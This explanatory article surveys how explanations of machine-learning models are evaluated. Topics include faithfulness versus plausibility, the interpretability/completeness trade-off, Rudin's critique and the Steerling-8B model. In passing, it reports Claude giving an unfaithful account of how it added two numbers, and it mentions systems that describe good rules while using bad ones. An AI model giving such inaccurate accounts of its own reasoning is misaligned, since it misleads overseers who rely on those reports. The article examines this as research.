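# Judging explanations of machine-learning models: criteria, tests and critiques of interpretability evaluation

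## What an explanation of a learned model is, and why it needs testing

An explanation of a machine-learning model is a statement, picture or simpler model meant to show why the model behaves as it does. A bank may want one for a loan refusal, a hospital for a diagnosis, or an engineer for a bug. Researchers in explainable AI, or interpretability, have invented hundreds of ways to produce explanations but have put much less work into finding out whether those explanations are right.

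### Why a trained model needs explaining

In ordinary software, a person writes the rules, so anyone who finds the line "refuse if income is below 20,000" in a lending program has found the reason for the refusal. In machine learning, the engineer writes only the form of a calculation, and training sets its numbers, called parameters. Training runs examples through the calculation and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to bring the output closer to the wanted answer. This produces a long calculation that works, but no line in it is the reason for a particular output. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, wrote in a 2025 essay that generative AI systems are "grown more than they are built", a phrase he credits to his colleague Chris Olah.

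Anyone who has a model can read its parameters, but ResNet, a popular image classifier, has about 50 million of them and performs about ten billion operations to classify one picture, according to *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018). A printout of all of these would be perfectly accurate, but no person could follow it, which is why Gilpin and colleagues judge explanations on both accuracy and ease of understanding. Reading a small part of the printout doesn't help much either, because what one parameter does depends on the others that act on the same signal.

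### The kinds of explanation

Most explanations in use are post hoc: someone produces them after training, for a model that nobody designed to be readable. One approach is to build a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the original, and read that instead. The best-known example is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed to explain one prediction at a time. LIME makes many altered copies of the input, each missing some of its words or image patches, and records the original model's output on every copy. It then fits a short weighted sum to those outputs, giving more weight to copies that resemble the input. Formally, if f is the original model and x the input, LIME picks the stand-in g that minimises L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g), where L measures how far g strays from f in the neighbourhood π_x of x, and Ω measures how complicated g is. Ribeiro and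 colleagues tried it on a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "atheism" with 94% accuracy. Among the words LIME listed as reasons were "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either. (Engineers use "surrogate" for something else, a fast emulator of a slow simulation, as Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*, point out. An emulator of that sort can be as opaque as any other model.)

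A feature attribution gives each part of the input a score meant to measure how much that part contributed to one output. Drawing the scores over an image produces a saliency map, which highlights the supposedly important regions. The word weights from LIME are also attributions, so the categories overlap.

Other methods examine the model's internal activity, the numbers it computes on the way to an output. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a chosen property, such as the tense of a sentence, from this activity. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that represents the activity as a few active features out of many. Researchers hope that each feature has one meaning that a person or a language model can put into words.

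A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that, according to the researcher, carries out one behaviour. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes one in a model asked for the capital of the state where Dallas is located. The researchers found features for "Dallas is in Texas" feeding into others for "the capital of Texas is Austin". When they swapped the Texas features for California ones, the model's answer changed to Sacramento.

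Explanations can also be written in plain words. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes free-text rationales from chain-of-thought reasoning, the steps a language model writes out before its answer. Both are self-explanations when the model that gave the answer also wrote them.

### No answer key

An explanation of a model's behaviour usually can't be compared with a known correct one, because the true causes are mostly unknown. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) makes this point and adds that interpretability tools matter most where no other method can check them. Its example is whether a language model recognised that it was being tested when nothing in its written output mentions a test. Developers use interpretability tools to investigate this question, but they hedge the results.

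So people instead judge an explanation by whether it looks right, which means comparing it with their own idea of how the task should be done. Suppose a saliency map for a picture of a dog highlights the grass. Either the model relies on the grass, or it relies on the dog and the map is wrong. A viewer can't tell which from the map alone. A map that highlights the dog is no better as evidence, because a method that only traces the outlines of objects would produce much the same map whatever the model did.

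Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a flawed classifier, so they knew what an accurate explanation of it should show. In its 20 training photographs, every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background. Of 27 graduate students with some machine-learning training, 10 trusted the classifier after seeing ten of its predictions. After they saw LIME's explanations, which highlighted the snow, 3 did, and the number who named snow or background as a likely cue rose from 12 to 25. The explanations helped the students judge the model correctly, but only because the explanations were accurate, and the students had no way to check that.

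Explanations that look right have misled researchers as well. *LLMs Explain't* (2026) reports on two ways of explaining language models that seemed to work under standard tools but failed once the experimenters added controls. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), attribution, probes, SAEs and even causal analyses can produce plausible-looking explanations of networks whose parameters are still random.

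Written explanations are probably the easiest kind to accept without checking. In *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) attribute this to language models' training on enormous amounts of human writing and then on human ratings of their answers, both of which reward text that reads like good reasoning. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) raises the worry that people may also be readier to accept an explanation that fits what they already believe. Its example is a medical explanation full of technical terms, which might convince a layperson while a doctor spots the faulty reasoning.

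### Plausibility and faithfulness

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. Most later work relies on this distinction. An explanation can be plausible, faithful, both or neither.

An explanation can be both plausible and faithful. On a problem that needed the square root of 0.64, Claude wrote out its steps, and researchers found features inside the model for one of the intermediate steps, the square root of 64.

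An explanation can be plausible but unfaithful. When asked how it had got 95 from 36 + 59, Claude described the method children learn at school, carrying the 1. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the computation and instead found one path that estimates the sum and another that works out its last digit.

An explanation can be faithful to a model even if people find it implausible. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized language models represent numbers as points on a helix, and proposed that the models add by manipulating this helix. Hardly anyone would guess this or find it natural, yet the helix was strongly causally involved in the models' addition.

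Neither: *LExT* (2025), a comparison of language models' explanations on medical questions, places the models Phi 3.5 and Meditron low on both scales.

In these cases, we judge whether an explanation is faithful by relying on other explanations, which could also be wrong. Anthropic says that its tracing captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, and that some of what it shows may be an artefact of the tools. The evidence that Claude didn't carry the 1 is much stronger than Claude's own account, but it isn't conclusive.

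Jacovi and Goldberg think it is dangerous to confuse how convincing an explanation is with how faithfully it reflects the model's reasoning. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but wrong, the judge will act on reasons that didn't produce the prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that human opinion of an explanation's quality should play no part in measuring faithfulness. People who could tell by looking whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. For the same reason, they rule out scoring explanations against ones that people have written, since those record how a person would do the task. They also argue that models need the same tests even when their designers call them inherently interpretable, because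 that label is itself a claim.

They go further and deny that helping the user is evidence of faithfulness. Suppose a system highlights words in a text as the reasons for its answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the answers with the nicer-looking highlights, and they make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers. The case is deliberately extreme, but any correlation between how good the explanations look and how often the model is right would have a similar but milder effect.

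If faithfulness required a perfect match, though, no readable explanation would be faithful, because an explanation simplifies the model and so will differ from it on some input. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want to measure how faithful a method is by degree, for a particular model and task or for a particular region of inputs. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, published in October 2026, takes the same graded view of a newer tool that describes a model's internal activity in sentences.

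### A loan model small enough to check

It helps to have one model whose reasoning is fully known. The following one is invented. It decides on loans from three facts about the applicant and computes

score = 0.2 + 0.6 × (high income or favoured postcode, or both) + 0.1 × (long employment),

where each bracket counts as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. A score of 0.5 or more means approval.

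| Income | Postcode | Short employment | Long employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | not favoured | 0.2, refused | 0.3, refused |
| high | not favoured | 0.8, approved | 0.9, approved |
| low | favoured | 0.8, approved | 0.9, approved |
| high | favoured | 0.8, approved | 0.9, approved |

The model gives an applicant with a high income, a favoured postcode and long employment a score of 0.9 and approves her. The bank tells her she was "approved because of high income". Most people expect a lender to reason this way, and a high income is enough for approval. But she would naturally conclude that the bank would have turned her down if her income were low. The table shows the same score of 0.9 for that case, because her postcode was enough by itself. The explanation leaves out the postcode's effect, which a regulator would most want to know about.

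The same sentence is accurate for an applicant with a high income and a postcode that is not favoured, because with a low income the score would fall to 0.2 or 0.3 and the model would refuse. So the explanation is faithful for some applicants and misleading for others, and its wording doesn't show which. "Approved because of long employment" would sound nearly as reasonable but would be worse, because employment moves the score by 0.1 and never changes the decision for any applicant.

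All of this is easy to see because the formula is on the page. If the model had 50 million parameters instead, the bank's sentence would sound just as good, but someone would have to test it.

### How often researchers test their explanations

For a long time, most papers introducing explanation methods didn't test them. The standard survey is *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022), which covers 312 papers from twelve leading computer-science conferences between 2014 and 2020, each introducing a new explanation method. Of these, 33% offered only anecdotal evidence, typically a few examples that looked reasonable. About 58% included a quantitative test and 22% a study with users, and fewer than a quarter of those user studies involved experts in the relevant field. These figures are better than those from earlier surveys with other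 samples, one of which found quantitative evaluation in only 5% of papers.

The 58% figure makes the field look somewhat better than it is. Nauta and colleagues distinguish twelve properties of a good explanation, and 73 of the papers measured exactly one of them. Often that one was coherence, their term for agreement with prior knowledge and beliefs, so a paper could report careful numbers and still have measured only how plausible its explanations were.

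The newest count covers 617 papers from three major machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, had a language model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each paper. They found that 77% proposed a new method, while 56% claimed to evaluate faithfulness and 11% included a user study. These figures reflect what the papers claim and don't measure the quality of their tests. The check on the language model's accuracy was also small, with the model agreeing with the researchers on 88% of 25 sampled answers. The figures aren't directly comparable with the older ones because the conferences and questions differ. Still, 56% is not a high rate, given that faithfulness is what makes an explanation an explanation of the model.

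Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) report a much lower figure in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They found 18,254 papers on the subject and could confirm a human evaluation in only 128 of them, or 0.7%. That is almost certainly too low, because they read only the 253 papers whose title or abstract contained phrases such as "user evaluation" or "human feedback", and their search terms did not include "user study", a very common name for this kind of test. They say the search might be off by a factor of ten, which would bring the figure to 7%, not far from the 11% of Moshkovitz and colleagues. The content of the evaluations they found may be more informative than the count, since many simply asked participants whether they thought the method was explainable, yes or no.

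Practice outside the conferences seems similar, judging from a small survey. Moshkovitz and colleagues asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project that used explanations. The most common check, used by 44.1%, was to compare the explanation with what experts already believed. Another 23.5% either had not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it, and 44.1% said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality.

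## Gilpin et al.'s argument for judging both interpretability and completeness

In *Explaining Explanations*, a 2018 survey of ways to explain deep neural networks, Gilpin and colleagues at MIT argue that a good explanation must be both understandable to people and complete. They say these two aims conflict, so evaluators should look at how a method trades one for the other.

### Two aims that conflict

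Gilpin and colleagues call an explanation interpretable if it describes the system's internals in a way people can understand. This depends on the reader, since the description has to be simple enough for that person and use vocabulary they understand. They call an explanation complete if it describes the system's operation accurately, and more complete if it lets people anticipate the system's behavior in more situations.

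Accounts of explanation from other fields often leave out the second test, completeness. *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability* (2020) discusses work by psychologists and philosophers who rate explanations on qualities such as simplicity and breadth. These researchers assume that the explanation is true, because there would be little point in discussing a false one. An explanation of a trained model is often only an approximation, so an evaluator has to check whether it is true of the model.

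A full printout of a network's operations and parameters is perfectly complete under Gilpin and colleagues' definition, but people can't read it. A description that people grasp at once usually leaves out much of what they would need to predict the network's behaviour. One method in the survey, DeepRED, converts a network into a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions. The trees follow the network closely but can be very large. Cutting one down to a page would make it readable, but it would then disagree with the network more often.

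### Why ratings reward persuasion

Gilpin and colleagues advise against relying on people's preferences among explanations to settle the compromise between interpretability and completeness. They take their reason from Herman's position paper *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (2017). It distinguishes descriptive explanations, which are as faithful to the model as their format allows, from persuasive ones, which give up some faithfulness to suit the user.

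Herman starts from studies showing that people better understand and trust models that match their expectations. If those expectations are wrong, an explanation can earn a higher rating by matching them rather than the model. Researchers then publish and imitate the highest-rated methods, so the field can drift towards persuasion without anyone meaning to mislead. Herman ran no experiment to test this, but Yang, Du and Hu (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning*, cite a consistent finding that users' satisfaction with explanations depended largely on their response time and had no clear relation to accuracy.

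Gilpin and colleagues summarise Herman's warning as one about a bias towards simpler descriptions, but the warning is broader. Catering to a user's mistaken beliefs can also make an explanation more complicated. Someone who believes that lenders weigh many factors might prefer "approved because of high income and long employment" to the bank's shorter sentence, even though employment never changes the loan model's decisions.

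Herman's main remedy has two steps. A researcher might first fit the most faithful decision tree they can, perhaps 40 questions deep, and then cut it to 10 for the reader. The first step needs no human ratings, and comparing the two trees shows how much the second step reduced faithfulness.

Gilpin and colleagues also consider it "fundamentally unethical" to offer a simplified description in order to increase trust if users can't understand its limitations, and worse if someone has optimised it to hide undesirable features of the system. Simplifying is still acceptable when users can understand what the description leaves out. The bank could say, for example, "approved because of high income, though a favoured postcode would also have been enough".

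### Judging the whole curve

If every explanation is a compromise between interpretability and completeness, testing one explanation at one level of detail reveals little about the method that produced it. Gilpin and colleagues therefore want evaluators to assess a method along the whole curve from maximum interpretability to maximum completeness. This is fairly easy with LIME. An evaluator can limit the explanation to one word, then five, then twenty, and measure each time how closely LIME's stand-in model matches the original. The curves of two methods may cross, so that one gives better short explanations and the other better long ones.

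The loan model is small enough to draw the curve completely. It has eight types of applicant, and suppose all eight are equally common.

| Explanation | Facts needed about the applicant | Decisions predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| "Everyone is approved" | 0 | 6 of 8 (75%) |
| "Approved if income is high" | 1 | 6 of 8 (75%) |
| "Approved if income is high or the postcode is favoured" | 2 | 8 of 8 (100%) |
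| The full formula | 3 | 8 of 8 (100%), with exact scores |

By this count, the income explanation is no more complete than the empty one above it, although it sounds informative. Adding the postcode raises the figure to 100%. An evaluator would think the model hard to explain if they tried only one-factor explanations, but easy if they allowed two factors.

"Everyone is approved" and the income rule both score 75%, but they make different mistakes. The first wrongly predicts approval for both types of applicant whom the model refuses. The income rule correctly predicts those refusals, but wrongly predicts refusal for two types with low incomes and favoured postcodes. It therefore carries some information that a count of correct predictions doesn't show. By symmetry, "Approved if the postcode is favoured" also scores 75%. A bank that wanted to keep quiet about postcodes could therefore choose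 the income rule without lowering measured completeness. Gilpin and colleagues consider this the worst case.

The figures also depend on who applies. If half of all applicants had high incomes, 2% lived in favoured postcodes, and the two were unrelated, the income rule would be right 99% of the time. It would still be wrong about every low-income applicant in a favoured postcode.

*Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) reports a similar problem with LIME on real data. LIME's stand-in models had low average error over the neighbourhood of the input. But users take an explanation to apply to cases that share the features it names. On those cases, LIME did worse than a method designed to be accurate there on 15 of 16 datasets, and tied on the other. A single percentage for completeness can therefore be high even when the explanation is wrong for the cases users apply it to.

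### Which test suits which explanation

Gilpin and colleagues sort explanations by what they explain. An explanation of processing is like a trace of a running program, and an explanation of representation is like a description of the program's data structures. They put networks built to produce their own explanations in a separate class. They list four kinds of evaluation and suggest two for each class.

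| Class | Question | Examples | Suggested evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processing | Why does this input lead to this output? | surrogates, decision trees, saliency maps | completeness compared with the model; completeness on a substitute task |
| Representation | What information does the network contain? | the role of a layer, of a single unit or of a direction in the activity | completeness on a substitute task; ability to detect biased models |
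| Explanation-producing | How can the network explain its own behaviour? | attention weights, generated sentences | human evaluation; ability to detect biased models |

An evaluator can run a surrogate beside the original model and count how often their predictions disagree. A saliency map makes no predictions, so it needs a substitute task. The evaluator can measure directly, though slowly, how sensitive the model is to each part of an image by covering the parts in turn and seeing how much the output changes, and then check how well the map agrees with these measurements. For a single unit inside a network, the substitute task might be to find all the pixels that belong to some labelled object. To test whether an explanation can detect a biased model, the evaluator checks whether it exposes a bias they already know about.

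Human evaluators can use an explanation to predict the model's behavior or find its biases, and Gilpin and colleagues point to user-study designs by Doshi-Velez and Kim that might help. Evaluators can also just say whether an explanation is reasonable, but for systems that explain themselves, this judgment is ambiguous in the same way as the saliency map that highlighted grass. A strange explanation may come from a strange decision or from a bad description of a sensible one, and a system can also use bad rules but describe good ones.

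If the loan system wrote "approved because of a favoured postcode", most readers would object, even though for some applicants the sentence is accurate and the fault lies with the model. They would not object to the misleading sentence about income. Ratings alone therefore can't separate a bad model from a bad explainer. The survey describes a system that answers questions about pictures and composes its explanation only after it has decided on the answer. Its explanations did well on user trust and rated quality.

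The suggested pairing is somewhat awkward because Gilpin and colleagues list human evaluation as the first test for explanation-producing systems, where they also find judgements of reasonableness least informative. Evaluating those systems therefore has to rely mostly on the bias test.

### Explanations for people outside the field

*Explaining Explanations to Society* (Gilpin, Testart and colleagues, 2019), a short sequel, applies the two measures to the explanations that the public and policymakers want. It calls most existing explanations "inside" explanations, because they help developers and other experts debug and validate systems. An "outside" explanation would serve people without technical training. It would have to be interpretable and complete, and explain both why an output happened and how it could have changed.

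In their example, an applicant who is refused a loan wants to know which attribute counted against her and what she would have to change. Earning $1,000 more a month might be enough, and she may manage that one day, but she can't change her ethnicity or when she applied.

The bank's sentence about income is incomplete because it leaves out the postcode. Either a higher income or a favoured postcode would reverse a refusal, so a full answer would mention both.

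Gilpin and colleagues conclude that none of the three classes can yet answer "why" questions. Explanation-producing systems come closest to answering the first question, but their explanations may not be true to the model. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with their own table, which lists "Why does this particular input lead to this particular output?" among the questions that processing methods can answer. They seem to expect more from an answer than a list of influential inputs, but they don't say how much more. They also warn that explaining one algorithm is not enough when it is part of a larger system. After an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian, it took several weeks to find the root cause in the software.

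### Where the definitions strain

Completeness covers both describing how a system works and predicting what it will do, and an explanation can predict correctly while describing the system wrongly. Suppose that everyone in a favoured postcode owns a home and nobody else does. The explanation "approved if income is high or the applicant owns a home" then predicts every decision, but it misdescribes the loan model, which receives no information about home ownership.

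The first paper would evaluate a surrogate by how closely it approximates the original model, and this surrogate would pass. The sequel restates completeness as being "true to the model" and adds that a simple model fitted to inputs and outputs does not completely represent the concepts and decisions inside the original. That definition excludes the homeowner explanation, but the sequel gives no way to score an explanation against it.

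A complete explanation should let someone anticipate a model's behaviour. A computer can use the printout of every parameter to do this, but a person working through ResNet's ten billion operations at one per second would need more than 300 years for a single picture. The printout explains nothing to that person, so completeness, like interpretability, apparently depends on the reader, and the two measures are less separate than they look.

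Interpretability has no unit of measurement. For LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues used the depth of a decision tree or the number of non-zero weights, and said that this measures complexity "as opposed to interpretability". The two are related, but an explanation with ten familiar words may be easier to follow than one with two obscure ones. Any plotted curve of interpretability against completeness will therefore use a proxy like this on one axis.

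Slides from April 2020 on the work of Gilpin and colleagues describe current metrics as "fuzzy" and leave open whether there is a provable trade-off between completeness and interpretability. Gilpin lists the same question as future work in a later lecture, *Explaining Explanations in AI*.

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, proves one version of it. Let K(f) be the length in bits of the shortest computer program that does what model f does. An explanation g is simpler than the model if K(g) is less than K(f). Rao shows that any simpler explanation must differ from the model on at least one input. If g matched f everywhere, the shortest program for g would also compute f in fewer than K(f) bits, which contradicts the definition of K(f).

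This limit is real, but it doesn't establish that the disagreements matter, since they could all lie on inputs that never occur. Nobody can compute K(f) in general, so nobody knows how far a given network could shrink before errors became unavoidable. Rao also assumes that program length measures the mental effort of understanding, but some very short programs are hard to follow. In the loan model, "income or postcode" already fully explains the decisions, so a complete explanation takes the reader almost no extra effort. Rao's other results are more encouraging for methods like LIME, because they show that an explanation of a limited region can be much simpler than one of the whole model and still be accurate there.

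### Rudin's alternative

Interpretability and completeness conflict only when the explanation captures less than the whole model. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) points out that a model people can fully understand is its own explanation, both faithful and simple. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that people should build such models for decisions about bail, credit or medical treatment instead of trying to explain opaque ones.

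Rudin accepts that a readable explanation of an opaque model can't be complete. If it matched the model perfectly, she writes, nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, so users can trust neither the explanation nor the model. But she calls it a myth that a model must predict less accurately to be more interpretable.

Rudin's sharpest objection is that an explanation can predict a model's output well using features that the model doesn't use. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in parole and bail decisions. Journalists at ProPublica approximated it with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not depend on race except through race's correlation with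 age and criminal history. Gilpin and colleagues cite the ProPublica investigation on their first page as evidence that COMPAS was unreliable and racially biased, and that people need explanations. If Rudin is right, part of that investigation also shows how a fairly accurate surrogate can mislead people.

Her evidence on accuracy comes mainly from cases where the data are tables of meaningful facts. An algorithm called CORELS produced a model whose only rule is to predict arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three priors, and otherwise to predict no arrest. On data from Broward County, Florida, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. In a 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO, the organisers told entrants to build a black box and then explain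 it. Interpretable models predicted just as well on the data, and one of them won a prize.

CORELS looks for the model that minimises

(share of training cases it gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules).

With λ = 0.01, it adds a rule only if the rule removes at least one percentage point of error. LIME's formula also adds a penalty for complexity to an error, but LIME's error is disagreement with another model, whereas here it is disagreement with the facts, and there is no second model for the rules to misrepresent.

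Rudin also gives a reason to expect good interpretable models in many fields. A limited dataset usually allows many different models of about equal accuracy, which she calls the Rashomon set. If this set is large and varied enough, it probably includes a simple model. She presents this as a theory about what to expect, and finding the simple model can still take heavy computation and expert knowledge. Interpretability can also help in practice. When she and others predicted failures in New York's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Understanding the results helped them find errors in the data, and correcting those errors brought significant improvements.

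### Replies to Rudin

The COMPAS comparison supports Rudin's argument less than it appears to. She acknowledges that COMPAS is not a machine-learning model and that people could probably interpret it if its owner published it. The comparison shows that using a secret formula with 130 inputs did not improve accuracy. It provides little evidence about neural networks that process images or text, whose inputs aren't meaningful facts. Rudin does discuss an image classifier that compares parts of a picture with typical parts from its training images, such as the head of a blue jay, and reports that it is about as accurate as the opaque networks it came from.

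Wider comparisons have produced mixed results, including two described in *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025). Johansson and colleagues compared models on 16 biopharmaceutical classification tasks and found that opaque models were more accurate, though the penalty for using an interpretable one was limited. A study of real-world policy problems found no direct trade-off, but also found that interpretable models weren't inherently easier to explain. The second study supports Rudin on accuracy but counts against the supposed benefit of interpretable models. *Improving Explanations* (2026) still calls the question contentious and attributes this largely to the lack of an objective measure of interpretability.

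Another problem is that "wrong 10% of the time" implies "not to be trusted" only if users can't tell which 10% is wrong. If someone has mapped where the explanation fails, it remains useful for the other 90%, which is roughly why Jacovi and Goldberg wanted to measure faithfulness by degree and by region.

Designing a model to be interpretable also doesn't guarantee that it is. Rudin herself complains that older tree-building methods may use 200 conditions where five would do. Yang and colleagues treat explanations that are part of a model's design as fully faithful, and they include attention weights among them. But attention weights show only which parts of the input a network focuses on, not how it uses them. In Rudin's example, a photograph of a husky, the attention map supporting "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the one supporting "transverse flute".

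*Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) combines the two trade-offs by deriving a limit that links the complexity of the environment, the AI's performance, complete faithfulness and interpretability, whatever form the explanation takes. On this view, Rudin's examples succeed because a few well-chosen facts capture most of what anyone can predict about reoffending or unpaid loans, while writing a paragraph of fluent text is a much harder case.

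### An interpretable language model

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues at the company Guide Labs addressed that case in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026). They built the means of explaining their eight-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B, into its training. One member of the team, Julius Adebayo, also co-wrote the sequel by Gilpin and colleagues.

They first used language models to tag text samples and grouped the tags into about 33,700 named concepts. Next they labelled the training text with these concepts. Inside Steerling-8B they placed an extra layer just before the output, which splits the network's internal signal into a part made of named concepts, a part made of further concepts that the model learns without names, and a remainder. The output step only multiplies and adds, so the model's score for any possible next word splits exactly in the same way:

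score = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder.

To measure how much the concept layer reduced performance, they trained smaller language models with and without it, across a thousandfold range of computing power. They report a small reduction that stayed the same at every scale. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. This is good evidence that interpretability need not reduce performance more as models grow. The size of the reduction is less certain, because the concept layer made up most of the parameters in the smallest models and distorted their results, and the open models differ from Steerling-8B in many other ways.

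The concepts account for 87.6% of the total size of the contributions to the model's scores. That figure includes unnamed concepts, so the share from concepts with human-readable names is lower. Madsen and colleagues could have raised the figure to 100% by removing the remainder, but they kept it because removing it made the model noticeably less capable, which is the same trade-off on a smaller scale.

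The names are also imperfect. When nine people saw only the words most typical of a concept, they found a recognisable idea in 55% of their responses and called 17% incoherent or noisy. In a second round, people judged that the automatically generated names fit the words at least as well as names written by other people. Both rounds tested words in the labelled text, so they don't show that the matching variable inside Steerling-8B has the same meaning. A late version from the main training run did not respond reliably when the researchers tried to steer it through its concepts, and they attributed this partly to the absence of such steering during training.

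Madsen and colleagues' guarantee covers particular questions, such as how much each concept added to a word's score. They don't claim that people can understand the whole model. The layers that determine which concepts are active are still an ordinary neural network, and explaining them still requires post hoc methods.

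## Stating what the explanation claims and what it is for

Madsen and colleagues' guarantee for Steerling-8B is checkable because they said exactly what it covers. Most explanations come with a vaguer claim, such as that a model "looks at income", or are said only to make the model interpretable. In either case, an evaluator can't choose a test until someone has written down what the claim means and what people will use the explanation for.

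### One word for several aims

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2018) complains that many researchers declare their models interpretable "axiomatically", without further argument. Few define the word. Lipton suggests that either everyone agrees on its meaning but nobody has written it down, or it has no settled meaning and claims that use it are only quasi-scientific. His reading of the literature supports the second possibility.

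Researchers have wanted interpretability for different purposes: to have grounds for trusting a model, discover causes in the world, find out whether the model would work in new conditions, give useful information to a human decision-maker, or check that decisions were fair. An explanation can serve one of these purposes and fail at another. A diagnosis system that shows a doctor similar past cases may be informative without revealing anything about how it works. Lipton points out that if trust just means confidence that a model performs well, a good accuracy figure should be enough.

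One of his examples, from work by Caruana and colleagues, shows why the purpose of an explanation matters. A model that predicted deaths from pneumonia gave patients a lower risk if they also had asthma, presumably because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively. "Asthma lowered the predicted risk" is a faithful explanation of the model's output, but a doctor who read it as a medical fact could do serious harm. Someone who wants to use the model to decide whom to treat first needs to test whether the pattern would hold once the model's predictions changed the treatment.

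Lipton also questions the common belief that linear models, which add up weighted inputs, are interpretable and neural networks are not. Nobody can hold a linear model with thousands of inputs in mind. Even a single weight can mislead. For example, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs also record old age or infancy. He concludes that anyone who calls a model interpretable should settle on a specific definition, and that anyone who offers a post hoc explanation should state its objective and give evidence that it achieves it.

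### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *A Roadmap for a Rigorous Science of Interpretability*, think people need explanations when they can't fully specify what they want from a system. A bank that wants fair lending, for example, can't list every kind of discrimination in advance. Sorting letters by postal code needs no explanation, because people already trust a system that has worked well in practice. For cases where people do need explanations, Doshi-Velez and Kim propose three levels of evaluation.

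| Level | Who does what | Cost | What a good result shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Experts do the real task, such as diagnosing patients | High, because experts' time is scarce and the experiment needs careful design | The explanation helps with that task |
| Human-grounded | Laypeople do a simplified task, such as predicting the model's output | Moderate | People can use this kind of explanation, provided the simple task keeps the essence of the real one |
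| Functionally grounded | Nobody; a computer calculates a proxy, such as the depth of a decision tree | Low | The explanation scores well on the proxy, which matters only if earlier studies linked the proxy to human understanding |

For the first level, Doshi-Velez and Kim want explanations compared with a demanding baseline, which is how much explanations written by people help other people with the same task. The second level covers several different experiments. In forward simulation, participants predict what the model will output, whether or not that output is right. In counterfactual simulation, they say what would have to change for the model to give a different output. Participants may also choose the better of two explanations, which measures only plausibility.

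The table ranks tests by how close they are to real use, so the test at the top is not necessarily the best. A useful explanation can still be false, like the highlights in Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system. Someone who claims that such highlights show what the model relied on needs a test of the model, and that test might involve no people.

A result at one level is also weak evidence about another until someone has shown that the two agree. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest building a large grid with real tasks as rows, explanation methods as columns and measured performance in each cell. Researchers could then look for hidden factors that make tasks alike. Doshi-Velez and Kim guess that these include the user's expertise, the time available, and whether the user wants to understand one decision or a general pattern. For example, a clinician at the bedside has to decide quickly, while a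 scientist studying a large biological dataset may have days. Filling the grid would be expensive because every cell requires an experiment in a real application.

### Claims that evidence could refute

Knowing an explanation's purpose doesn't help much if its claim is compatible with any result. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argue that the field relies too much on intuition, usually about which parts of an example seem important or what a single neuron seems to respond to, and that this has sometimes produced illusory progress. For example, a researcher can tell a sensible story about a saliency map whether it highlights the dog or the grass in a photo. They want researchers to state hypotheses that could fail, and they rewrite one claim step by step from very weak to strong.

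*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sets three standards for claims about a model and ties each to a use. A claim is falsifiable if a targeted test could prove it wrong, and such claims help engineers repair a known fault. A claim is reproducible if researchers find the same mechanism across repeated runs and altered inputs, which helps engineers detect bad reasoning behind a good answer. A claim is predictive if it lets researchers say in advance how the model will behave in new conditions, which helps engineers anticipate faults nobody has seen yet.

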